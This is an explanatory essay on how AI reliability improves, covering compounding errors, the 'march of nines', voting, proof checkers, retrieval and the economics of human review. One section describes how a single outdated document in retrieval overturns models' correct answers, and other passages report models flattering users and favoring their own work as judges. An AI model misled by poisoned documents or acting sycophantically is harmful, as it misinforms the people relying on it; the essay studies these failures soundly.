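If accuracy per step rises from 99% to 99.5%, 99.75% and then 99.87%, each gain is half the size of the one before, so progress seems to stall on a chart of accuracy. This is the illusion in the paper's title, because the length of task that the model completes half the time doubles with each gain, from 69 steps to about 550. METR's exponential trend is therefore compatible with shrinking improvements in accuracy on short questions.

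The models also made more errors per turn as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues considered two causes, the growing length of the text the models had to read and the models' own earlier mistakes in that text. To separate the two causes, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong totals, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

When the record had no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. It hardly affected very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. But the more errors the researchers inserted, the more new ones every model made, and greater size did not help. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It probably happens because pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same pattern, and a record full of wrong sums most plausibly continues with another. The researchers found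 the same effect in more realistic tests of agents, including GAIA.

When the researchers let Qwen3 models write out their reasoning, accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or they may start afresh on each turn, because the software removes their earlier reasoning and their new reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. Removing old turns from the record also helped models that do not reason, but telling those models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

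Sinha and colleagues then asked how many additions a model could do in a single reply with at least 80% success. Without any working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six. With it, the results were much better:

| Model | Additions in one reply | Implied rate of unrepaired errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
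| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column assumes a constant error rate, which gives GPT-5 about 99.99% reliability per addition in 2025. But the additions can be done in any order, so a model can split them into groups. Real work also rarely consists of thousands of identical steps.

The experiment is good evidence that errors can cause further errors, and that this is a property of some training methods, not of language models in general. It also fits Fan and colleagues' finding that hallucination worsens as a conversation gets longer. But Sinha and colleagues counted a task as failed after one wrong total, even if the model later corrected it. An agent that can test its work and correct its mistakes may do much better than such a count suggests.

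### Long tasks at work

METR's tasks offer plenty of feedback because a program can check the results. Other work offers less, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole instead of a program scoring it. In one of its new tests, models had to design an AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff judged none of the designs good enough to use, although they rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model a year earlier had been clearly below it.

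Two companies have released data on their own staff's use of agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, used this data and similar figures from Google to estimate 80% horizons for real work. Faisal gives Naam's results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

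The size of that gap is uncertain. Naam derived the longer estimates from the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, rather than taking them from METR measurements. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length, and Naam lists impossible tasks among the objections he has received. If 15% of the tasks that staff hand over cannot be done as described, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a constant hazard rate, that alone would cut its 80% horizon by almost three quarters. If 20% were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon.

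OpenAI's figures also suggest that length is not the main difficulty. If its agents complete 46% of tasks that take about three hours, the half-life model implies that they should complete 80% of tasks that take about 50 minutes. Naam estimates that the actual figure is 16 minutes. On this evidence, OpenAI's agents fail short tasks considerably more often than they would if small errors were simply adding up, so cutting long projects into short pieces would improve reliability less than *p*ⁿ implies.

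## How fast do errors disappear, and what does each further nine cost?

A model that succeeds at 90% of its tasks needs three more nines of reliability before it can do work that tolerates only one failure in ten thousand. That requirement hardly affects a forecast if each nine takes a few months, but it delays the work by a decade or more if each takes several years.

### The march of nines

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, that "every single nine is the same amount of work." He calls this a march of nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has only the first nine, and a product may need four or five. Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022 and guessed that the company gained two or three nines in those five years.

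His claim is that each nine takes the same work, not that each is harder than the last. If a nine takes an amount of work *w*, then after a total amount *W* the error rate is

starting error rate × 10^(−*W*/*w*).

A team working at a steady pace therefore gains nines at a steady pace, but each nine prevents only a tenth as many failures as the one before.

Two or three nines in five years is one every 20 to 30 months, so the error rate halved every six to nine months. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take about seven to ten years. In the same interview, Karpathy estimated that agents would need about a decade to work as well as a human employee. He said his time at Tesla had influenced his timelines but described the estimate as mostly intuition.

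Whether each nine takes the same work depends on how many rare causes of failure there are. Suppose developers fix the causes one by one, starting with the most common. If each cause is half as common as the one before, every three or four fixes remove about nine tenths of the remaining failures, as Karpathy's rule requires. But suppose the second cause is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, the tenth a hundredth, and so on. The first ten fixes then remove 94% of failures, but removing nine tenths of the rest takes about 95 more fixes, and removing nine tenths of what remains after that takes about 950 more. Better training can remove many causes at once, so a language model may gain nines faster than in either example.

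### Driverless cars as a precedent

One faultless ride in a self-driving car is weak evidence that the car is reliable, because a car that fails on one ride in ten will still give a faultless ride 90% of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a truck driving itself on roads in 1986. In about 2014, Karpathy took a faultless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car and thought the technology was very close.

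According to Patel, thousands of cars were driving themselves by October 2025, but Karpathy said the work on self-driving was nowhere near done. He expected it to be done when people no longer needed driving licenses. He thought Waymo still had few cars and was not yet economical, and that staff in remote centers helped the cars more than passengers might expect, though he said he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system.

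The comparison works best where a single failure can do serious harm. Karpathy says this is true of much professional software, because one mistake can expose the personal data of millions of people. He excludes casual programming, where little depends on the result. Patel puts the human standard for driving at one mistake in 400,000 miles, or about 5.6 nines per mile.

An AI system may also need more nines than a person because it does more work. Patel points out that an agent which makes one serious mistake per seven years of human work will make that mistake much sooner than a person would. A thousand copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, would do seven years of work in about six hours and make about four such mistakes a day.

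Patel also suggested reasons why language models might advance faster than self-driving cars did. Developers spent much of their time teaching the cars to recognize their surroundings and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations. Language models already have some of this general understanding, so preparing one for a new job may be more like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy only partly agreed, because he thought models still had many gaps and programming involved a wider range of situations than driving. He agreed more readily that software is far easier to change than anything physical. Running another copy of a model also costs much less than building another car.

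A driverless car also has to react in a fraction of a second and cannot undo a collision, while most office work leaves time to find and correct mistakes. A driverless taxi earns nothing until it is safe enough to carry passengers, but a writing or programming assistant can be worth paying for at 90% reliability, and its developers can use the income and the reported failures to improve it.

Self-driving's record is therefore a better guide to jobs where mistakes are serious and irreversible than to office work in general. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, a reply to the interview, objects that even if Karpathy's estimate of a decade is right for AI as a whole, "10 years is still not that much time."

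### If errors follow a power law

Karpathy was describing engineers' work. Developers of language models also reduce errors by using more computing power, and the amount they need may grow steeply with each nine. In pretraining, a model's average prediction error falls roughly as a power of the computing power used. Suppose that failures on real tasks follow the same kind of rule:

error rate = *k* × *C*^(−*a*),

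where *C* is computing power, *k* is a constant and *a* sets how strongly errors respond to computing power. To cut errors tenfold, developers must multiply *C* by a number *r* for which *r*^(−*a*) = 1/10. That number is 10^(1/*a*). If *a* is 0.5, each nine takes 100 times as much computing power as the one before. If *a* is 0.1, it takes ten billion times as much.

Developers could still gain nines at a steady pace on a fixed budget if computing power became cheaper by the same factor every year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given test score has fallen about 13-fold a year. If the price of *C* fell that fast, a nine would take

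ln 10 ÷ (*a* × ln 13) ≈ 0.9/*a* years.

The table gives the result for several hypothetical values of *a*. The last column uses a slower rate of 4.7-fold a year, which Roodman and Bye found for scores that models had first reached two years earlier.

| *a* | Extra computing power per nine | Years per nine, price falling 13-fold a year | Years per nine, price falling 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
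| 1 | 10-fold | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 100-fold | 1.8 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 10,000-fold | 3.6 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion-fold | 9 | 15 |

Epoch AI's full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), tracked the lowest price of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. For example, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. This is only an illustration, because Epoch AI did not measure the price of computing power or the price of a nine. A score of 75% is well short of one nine (90%), and a lower price for a score that models have already reached doesn't show what a higher score will cost.

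One reader of the article also asked how much of the fall came from AI companies selling at a loss with investors' money. Another argued that the full cost of a finished piece of work includes repeated attempts, checks and a person's approval, and expected this cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

Language models' measured error rates have recently fallen faster than Karpathy estimates Tesla's did. GPT-5.6 Sol got 12.8% of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong, and GPT-6.2 Astra got 2.2% wrong. Both models were released in 2026, so this is a gain of about three quarters of a nine in well under a year. The way the researchers selected the questions may favor the newer model. If the doubling of METR's time horizons every 131 days came entirely from fewer errors per hour of work, models would be gaining a nine every 14 months.

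Developers also spent more and more on computing power during this period, so each nine may have cost more than the last even if the pace was steady. If errors follow a power law and spending levels off, each further nine will take longer than it has so far.

### Fifty published findings, tested again

Another way to measure progress is to repeat old experiments on new models. Queen and Zou (2026) did this for 50 findings in the Stanford test *The shelf life of LLM findings*, using models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to see how the effect changed with a model's release date, then compared the size of the effect in September 2026 with its size in the original paper.

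| Result | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, overlooking facts in the middle of a long text, inventing references |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Inventing names of software packages, hallucinating about niche subjects |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Favoring its own work when acting as a judge |

A finding counts as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains. For a failure rate, that is a gain of at least 0.7 of a nine, so an expired failing can still be too common for much practical work. It can also remain strong in some models even though it has expired overall.

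In a 2023 study, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and tried to find every work it cited. They concluded that 55% of the references were fake. The finding would count as expired once the rate fell to 11%, and the best models are now well below that. Queen and Zou report that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invent references in response to the same prompts, though some other models still do. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate for leading models as at or near zero.

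According to Губайловский, the finding that expired fastest was that models reasoned at length about simple arithmetic. They stopped doing so within about six weeks of the finding's publication. Expired findings lasted 16 months on average. If errors fall to a fifth in that time, reliability gains one nine every 23 months, close to the pace Karpathy remembered at Tesla. But this average leaves out the 28 findings that have not expired.

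Models hallucinate less about niche subjects than they used to, but they still do it, as one would expect from the theorems about rare facts. The reversal curse also persists, in which a model that has learned that A is B cannot answer the question "Who or what is B?" Queen and Zou describe this and the difficulty of combining two separate facts to answer a question as structural limits. But both problems are less severe than when researchers first described them, which suggests slow improvement more than a fixed limit.

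Six of the eleven findings on flattery and deception no longer hold, including the finding that models give up a correct answer when a user challenges it. The results on flattery are therefore less discouraging than headlines about the study imply. The form of flattery that grew stronger is narrower, in that models praise something more when the user has said they like it.

These findings probably exaggerate how fast errors in general disappear. Researchers tend to publish striking failures, which are often partly due to chance or one model's quirks. In those cases, a second test would find a smaller effect even if models had not improved. The findings are also old, so they leave out problems that only recent models have.

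Publishing delays have the opposite effect, making current models look worse than they are when readers take results from older models as evidence about current ones. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models. Half of them tested models that were at least 474 days old, or nearly 16 months, when published. In 2026 the median age was 531 days. Turner gives the example of an April 2026 paper which reported that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on several kinds of exam question, but which had tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

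### The last few percent of a test

When a model scores 95% on a test, some of the remaining 5% may be mistakes in the test itself. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up samples from 15 older tests of mathematics, logic, reading and other basic skills. They gave each question to several leading models and checked by hand every question that at least one model appeared to get wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed questions that were ambiguous or impossible to answer, such as one that described ten cattle stalls and then asked about "each of the twenty stalls."

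On most of the 15 tests, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faulty questions or answer keys. About 5% of the questions the researchers checked in GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, had such faults. Leading models at the time scored about 95% on it, so their scores could not show whether they were nearly perfect or still making real mistakes.

Wrong answer keys can make steady progress look like a fixed limit. Suppose the key is wrong for 5% of a test's questions, and a model's error rate on the other questions falls from 5% to 0.5%, a gain of one nine. Its measured error rate on the whole test falls only from about 10% to 5.5%. The measured rate cannot fall below 5% however much the model improves, because even a perfect model would be marked wrong on every question with a wrong key.

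But the models also made real mistakes, and on most of the cleaned tests none of them answered everything correctly. In one question, someone regrets stirring coffee with a pen "because it got full of ink." Most models said "it" meant the pen rather than the coffee. When asked which of two events came second, several models named the first event more than 85% of the time. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their mistakes are poor evidence about current models.

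Vendrow and colleagues blame part of the problem on how researchers use tests. Models typically score below 50% on a new test, then improve until they level off at 90% or 95%. Researchers assume that the remaining errors are faults in the test and move on to a harder one. Developers therefore have little reason to work on the last few percent, and some errors may persist because nobody has tried to remove them.

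The cleaned tests, which contain between 100 and 274 questions each, are still too small to measure many nines. To show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in *N*, a tester needs about 3*N* attempts without a failure, because a system that fails once in *N* attempts on average has only about a 5% chance of getting through that many. A perfect score on 200 questions therefore shows only that the error rate is probably below 1.5%, which is not quite two nines.

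Demonstrating 99.99% reliability takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and 99.999% takes about 300,000. To show that it meets Patel's standard of one mistake in 400,000 miles, a car would have to drive about 1.2 million miles without a mistake. Even if Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same work to build, each one takes ten times as much testing to prove as the one before. Companies can gather some of this evidence from ordinary use, but only if they can tell which attempts failed.

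## Can checking make a system more reliable than its model?

Developers can add a nine of reliability without a better model by combining several answers from the one they have, or by adding a check that blocks wrong answers before they reach the user. If this works well and costs little, the third premise of the case for longer timelines is false, and a model's own error rate matters less than it seems to.

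### Voting

The simplest method is to ask the same question several times and take the majority answer. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every question and its errors are independent. At least three of five answers are then right with a probability of

0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² = 99.1%.

That is one more nine for five times the cost.

But a model with the same 90% average might always give the same wrong answer to 8% of questions and make random mistakes on about 2% of the others. Voting removes the random mistakes, but accuracy cannot pass 92% however many answers the software collects. Most of GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes on easy questions were repeated in this way. Voting lowers accuracy when a wrong answer is the most likely one. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority vote of five answers is right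 only 32% of the time.

### A million steps without a mistake

Voting helps most when a long task can be broken into small steps. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Reasoning models from 2025 could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes 31 or 63 moves, but with more disks their success rate soon fell to zero.

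*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The system ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does not reason at length.

Each call to the model produced a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, but no longer history, so the model never saw the kind of error-filled record that led to further errors in the running-total experiment. The software kept asking for the same move until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If the model gives the right answer with probability *p*, and only one wrong answer competes with it, the right one wins with probability

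1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*).

The table shows the effect when the model errs on one step in a thousand, roughly its error rate in the experiment when its replies were short.

| Required lead (*k*) | Errors per step after voting | Chance of 1,048,575 right moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 | 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three votes, so the run took at least three million calls. The number of calls grows only slightly faster than the length of the task, because each extra vote required cuts errors about a thousandfold. A task a thousand times as long would need a lead of four. Even a model that erred on one step in ten could probably finish the 20-disk puzzle with a lead of eight, using about ten calls per step.

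All this depends on errors being nearly independent. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But in the full run, a few steps had far higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. Errors also clustered in rambling replies, about a tenth of which were wrong. The software discarded any reply that was too long or had the wrong format and requested another, which made it rarer for the first two votes on a step to both be wrong.

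The Towers of Hanoi is a favorable case. People have long known a procedure that solves it, and Meyerson and colleagues put that procedure in every prompt. Each move has one right answer, short enough for software to compare votes exactly, and the position of the disks is all the information required for the next call. The researchers acknowledge that a few lines of ordinary code would also solve the puzzle. They wanted to test whether models can carry out a very long plan, and mostly left the question of whether models can devise one to later work. In an early trial, agents that also split up the problem themselves did well at multiplying large numbers.

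A research project has no such list of moves. Two good answers to "What should we try next?" rarely match word for word, which makes votes harder to count. A project with the wrong plan can also fail even if every step is correct.

### What a checker adds

A verifier, which is anything that checks a model's output, can reject an error that the model would repeat on every try. Suppose that a model is right 90% of the time, and that a verifier catches 95% of wrong answers but also rejects 5% of right ones. Of 1,000 answers:

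| | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 900 | 100 | 90% |
| Accepted | 855 | 5 | 99.4% |
| Rejected | 45 | 95 | 32% |

The verifier is 19 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, so its acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 19, from 9:1 to 171:1. If a second verifier had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently of the first, it would multiply the odds by 19 again, and 99.97% of the answers both accepted would be right.

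The 140 tasks with rejected answers still need to be done. Asking the model again works if its mistakes are random. But if the model always fails at the same 8% of tasks, the verifier has a 5% chance of accepting each new wrong answer, and after 14 attempts it has probably accepted one. A system that keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer will be right on about 92% of tasks, no better than with voting. It does much better if it stops after a few attempts and passes the task to a person.

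False alarms become a bigger share of rejections as models improve. If the model is right 99.9% of the time, the same verifier rejects about 51 of every 1,000 answers, and on average only one of those 51 is wrong. Whoever sorts through these rejections may decide the verifier isn't worth using.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a verifier that is close to perfect. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, and a small program called its kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that writing such proofs suits language models especially well. If a model writes nonsense, the checker rejects it and the model must try again, so hallucinations waste computing time but do not reach the finished proof.

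Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) shows how much difference checking makes. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. If each intermediate theorem had a 99.99% chance of being right and the proof needed all of them, an unchecked proof of this size would have only about a 5% chance of being sound. The checker rejects mistakes before later steps can build on them, so they do not accumulate.

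The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was even longer. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to produce 17.4 million lines of Lean. No one could have read that much in a day, yet the Lean community certified the proof the day after its release.

Some of the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came with Lean certificates. One of these was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Aaronson (2026) noted in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody yet understood any of the proofs. A certificate lets other mathematicians rely on a result before anyone understands why it is true. Without one, people have to check the result themselves first, which is slower.

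The method also works for software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover 239 entry points that engineers use for testing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They concern whether the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on inputs under 64 megabytes.

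Such a proof covers every input within its stated limits, so it also avoids the tenfold increase in testing that each additional nine of reliability requires.

### Proving the right statement

A proof checker can establish that a statement follows from its assumptions, but not that it is the statement people wanted to prove. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, two of which concern the statement. Number theorists had already vetted the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that version. For the other two checks, dozens of people reported that the code compiled, and several proof checkers accepted the result, including some written by outsiders in other programming languages.

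This is easy for famous conjectures, because mathematicians agreed on the wording long ago. For software, somebody has to write down what the program should do. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. Google DeepMind's agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines (0.4% of the total) that people have to trust. Those lines describe the required properties and the behavior of the processor, and a mistake in them could make the whole proof worthless.

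The specification can be missing. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an existing system in which a model writes programs in Dafny, a language with its own proof checker. The checker accepted 99.1% of the programs that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote for a set of simple coding tasks. But about 95% of the accepted programs contained no statement of what the result should be, so the checker had confirmed little more than that they were well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% had such a statement tied to a separate specification. The researchers blame the way people report such results more than the system itself, whose sample prompt included no such statements.

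A specification can also be too weak. If a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the answer not be negative, a program that always returns zero will pass. Vempaty and colleagues built a second system that always ties the proof to a specification. On two sets of tasks, 11% and 15% of the programs that passed the proof checker still failed tests that the system had not seen. The verified programs therefore fell short of one nine of reliability (90%) on both sets, though weak specifications may not explain every failure.

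Bugs can also be in code that the proofs don't cover. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. Its main theorem is that any data smaller than a gigabyte comes back unchanged after compression and decompression. Another AI agent, which did not know about the proofs, ran the program 105 million times on inputs designed to break it and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did find a bug in the unverified part that opens archive files, and another in the software that every Lean program runs on.

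These gaps limit formal checking, but it is still useful, since an attack of that size would probably have found many more faults in an ordinary compression program. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), writing for a company that sells verification, conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. A model can help write specifications too, but no proof checker can confirm that a specification matches what somebody intended.

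### Looking facts up

Most factual answers can't be formally proved, but a model can often look them up. In retrieval, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. This helps because many hallucinations occur when the model lacks the relevant facts. In the HalluHard tests, retrieval halved Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate to about 30%. The model's answers then depend on the documents being right.

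Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 cases in which official guidance or the law had reversed. In 2024, for example, the US Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine that courts should defer to federal agencies. The researchers first asked each model a question without any documents. If it answered correctly, they asked again with one genuine but outdated document.

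A single outdated document overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even without an instruction to trust it. With an instruction to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. GPT-5.5 was also vulnerable, even though it answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without documents. In a separate stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers.

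The models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials, so their weakness was judging when to trust a document. Giving them the dates of the document and the question made only a small difference. But if the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases tested, and the larger Llama model did so in at least 47. Changing the search software to favor recent documents prevented errors in 5 to 10 of every hundred answers, provided the dates were accurate.

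The researchers chose questions whose answers had changed and supplied only the old guidance, so these figures do not measure how often search misleads people. Suppose that on such questions a model is right 60% of the time from memory. Search finds the current guidance 90% of the time, and the model is then right 98% of the time. Otherwise search finds an outdated page, and the model keeps only two thirds of the answers it had right from memory. Overall accuracy rises from 60% to 92%, but about three quarters of the remaining errors come from outdated pages. A better model would remove few of those errors if it followed documents just as readily. Voting among several runs wouldn't help much either if they all read the same page.

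### When models check models

A second language model can check almost any kind of work, including work without tests or proofs. But it can miss errors because models tend to make the same mistakes, as most did on one spatial puzzle in *Humanity's First Exam*.

The verifier that reduced 100 errors to 5 would do worse if it shared some of the model's misconceptions. If 30 of the errors came from shared misconceptions, it would accept all 30 while still catching 95% of the other 70. About 34 errors would get through, and accuracy among accepted answers would be 96.2% instead of 99.4%. Adding a second verifier with the same misconceptions would raise accuracy only to 96.4%, whereas adding an independent one in the original example would have raised it to 99.97%. Developers can reduce the overlap by using models from different companies or giving the checker information that the first model lacked.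 They should not simply ask a model to judge itself, because Queen and Zou found that models' tendency to favor their own work has grown stronger.

References in scientific papers are a good test case, because a reference is either accurate or not and databases list most published work. The company GPTZero found invented citations in 53 of the 4,841 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models catch such errors, using 2,526 references, about three fifths of which contained something invented or wrong. The table shows results for some of the models.

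| Checker | Faulty references caught | Good references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% |

Faulty references are much rarer in practice than in this test. If one reference in a hundred were faulty, Claude Opus 4.7 would raise about 17 false alarms for every faulty reference it caught. An editor would have to check each alarm by hand before rejecting a paper because of it.

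Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more faulty references but also led to more false alarms, because the model tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match. Most models also wrongly flagged many papers published after their training data ended. A model working from memory cannot distinguish a paper that is too new from one that does not exist. Reminding models of their cutoff dates reduced the false alarms, but mostly because the models declined to give a verdict.

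The best results came from combining an ordinary program with a language model. The program compared each reference with databases according to fixed rules, and the model judged only the cases that the program could not settle. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model, this caught 99% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 4% of good ones. Kim and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, because they developed the program alongside the test. Still, it makes sense that the program and the model would complement each other, since they go wrong for different reasons. None of these checkers tests whether a cited paper supports the claim attached to it, which is much harder to establish.

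### Work with good checks and work without them

Checks outside the model can make up for its errors in mathematics and in a growing part of software. For much other work, it is still plausible that nothing outside the model can. The difference depends mostly on whether someone can say in advance what a right result looks like, and whether checking a result takes much less effort than producing it.

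| Work | Best available check | Errors that can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Proving a known conjecture | Proof checker | Almost none, once experts agree on the statement |
| Writing software | Tests and proofs | Requirements that nobody wrote down |
| Answering factual questions | Search and databases | Outdated or misread sources |
| Legal advice, management, research strategy | Another model or an experienced person | Mistakes that the checker shares, or that show only years later |

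Work can also move from one row to another. Until recently, proving a program correct took experts so long that few companies attempted it, and most software was only tested. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) expects people to build their technology around components they can verify. He has long argued that verifiability limits how much AI can do for its users. If he is right, firms will reorganize some jobs so that a machine can check more of the result.

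Even in software, some checks need people. By May 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible security flaws in open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed about 91% of those as real. Anthropic blamed a shortage of reviewers for the backlog.

AI research, which matters a great deal for timelines, includes some work that a program can check and some that people have to judge. A program can measure whether a change to the code makes training faster. But when METR asked models to design an AI evaluation, its staff had to read the designs to judge them, and found none good enough to use.

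## How reliable must AI be before people can hand work over to it?

The acceptable error rate for a job depends on how much harm an uncaught error does. A bad film recommendation wastes an evening, but a wrong dose of medicine can kill, so the success rate an AI system needs before people can stop supervising it varies greatly between jobs.

### The break-even rule

Suppose that a success is worth *V*, after paying for the computing, and that an uncaught failure costs *L*. If a system succeeds with probability *p* and nobody checks its work, the average gain per task is

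*pV* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *L*/(*V* + *L*).

| Cost of an uncaught failure | Success rate needed to break even |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the value of a success | 9% |
| Equal to it | 50% |
| 9 times as much | 90% |
| 99 times as much | 99% |
| 1,000 times as much | 99.9% |
| 100,000 times as much | 99.999% |

The algebra is the same as for an exam that deducts points for wrong answers, with *L*/*V* as the penalty. As on the exam, abstaining helps, because an agent that reports it could not finish a task takes some of its user's time but does not incur *L*.

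*L* is an average over all uncaught failures, so a few disasters can dominate it. Suppose one failure in a hundred does damage equal to 1,000 times the value of a success, and each of the others does damage equal to the value of one success. The average damage is then about 11 times the value of a success, and the system must succeed about 92% of the time. If the software asks a person to approve the few actions that could cause such large damage, such as large payments, the required rate falls to about 50%. Adding this approval step may be much easier than building a better model.

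### Work that a person reviews

Now suppose that a person reviews every result. Let *w* be the time the person would need to do the task by hand and *r* the time needed to review the AI's attempt. If the reviewer catches every failure and redoes those tasks from scratch, each task takes an average of

*r* + (1 − *p*)*w*.

If a person reviews the AI's work and redoes the task when it fails, using AI saves time on average when its chance of success is greater than the review time divided by the time the task takes by hand. For a three-hour task that takes 18 minutes to review, AI saves time if it succeeds more than 10% of the time.

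| AI's success rate | Person's time per task | Output compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 153 minutes | 1.2 times |
| 46% | 115 minutes | 1.6 times |
| 79% | 56 minutes | 3.2 times |
| 90% | 36 minutes | 5 times |
| 99% | 20 minutes | 9.1 times |
| 100% | 18 minutes | 10 times |

A system that fails on more than half of its tasks can therefore still be well worth using. But if each review took an hour, the system would have to succeed a third of the time to break even, and one that succeeded 25% of the time would slow its user down. In practice, failed attempts often contain something usable, so review is more worthwhile than the table suggests.

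Reviewers also miss errors. If they miss one failure in twenty, a system with a 46% success rate leaves 2.7% of the finished work wrong. That may be fine for a first draft, but not for work in which a failure does 1,000 times as much harm as a success does good. For 99.9% of the finished work to be correct with the same reviewers, the system must succeed 98% of the time.

### Assisting a person or replacing one

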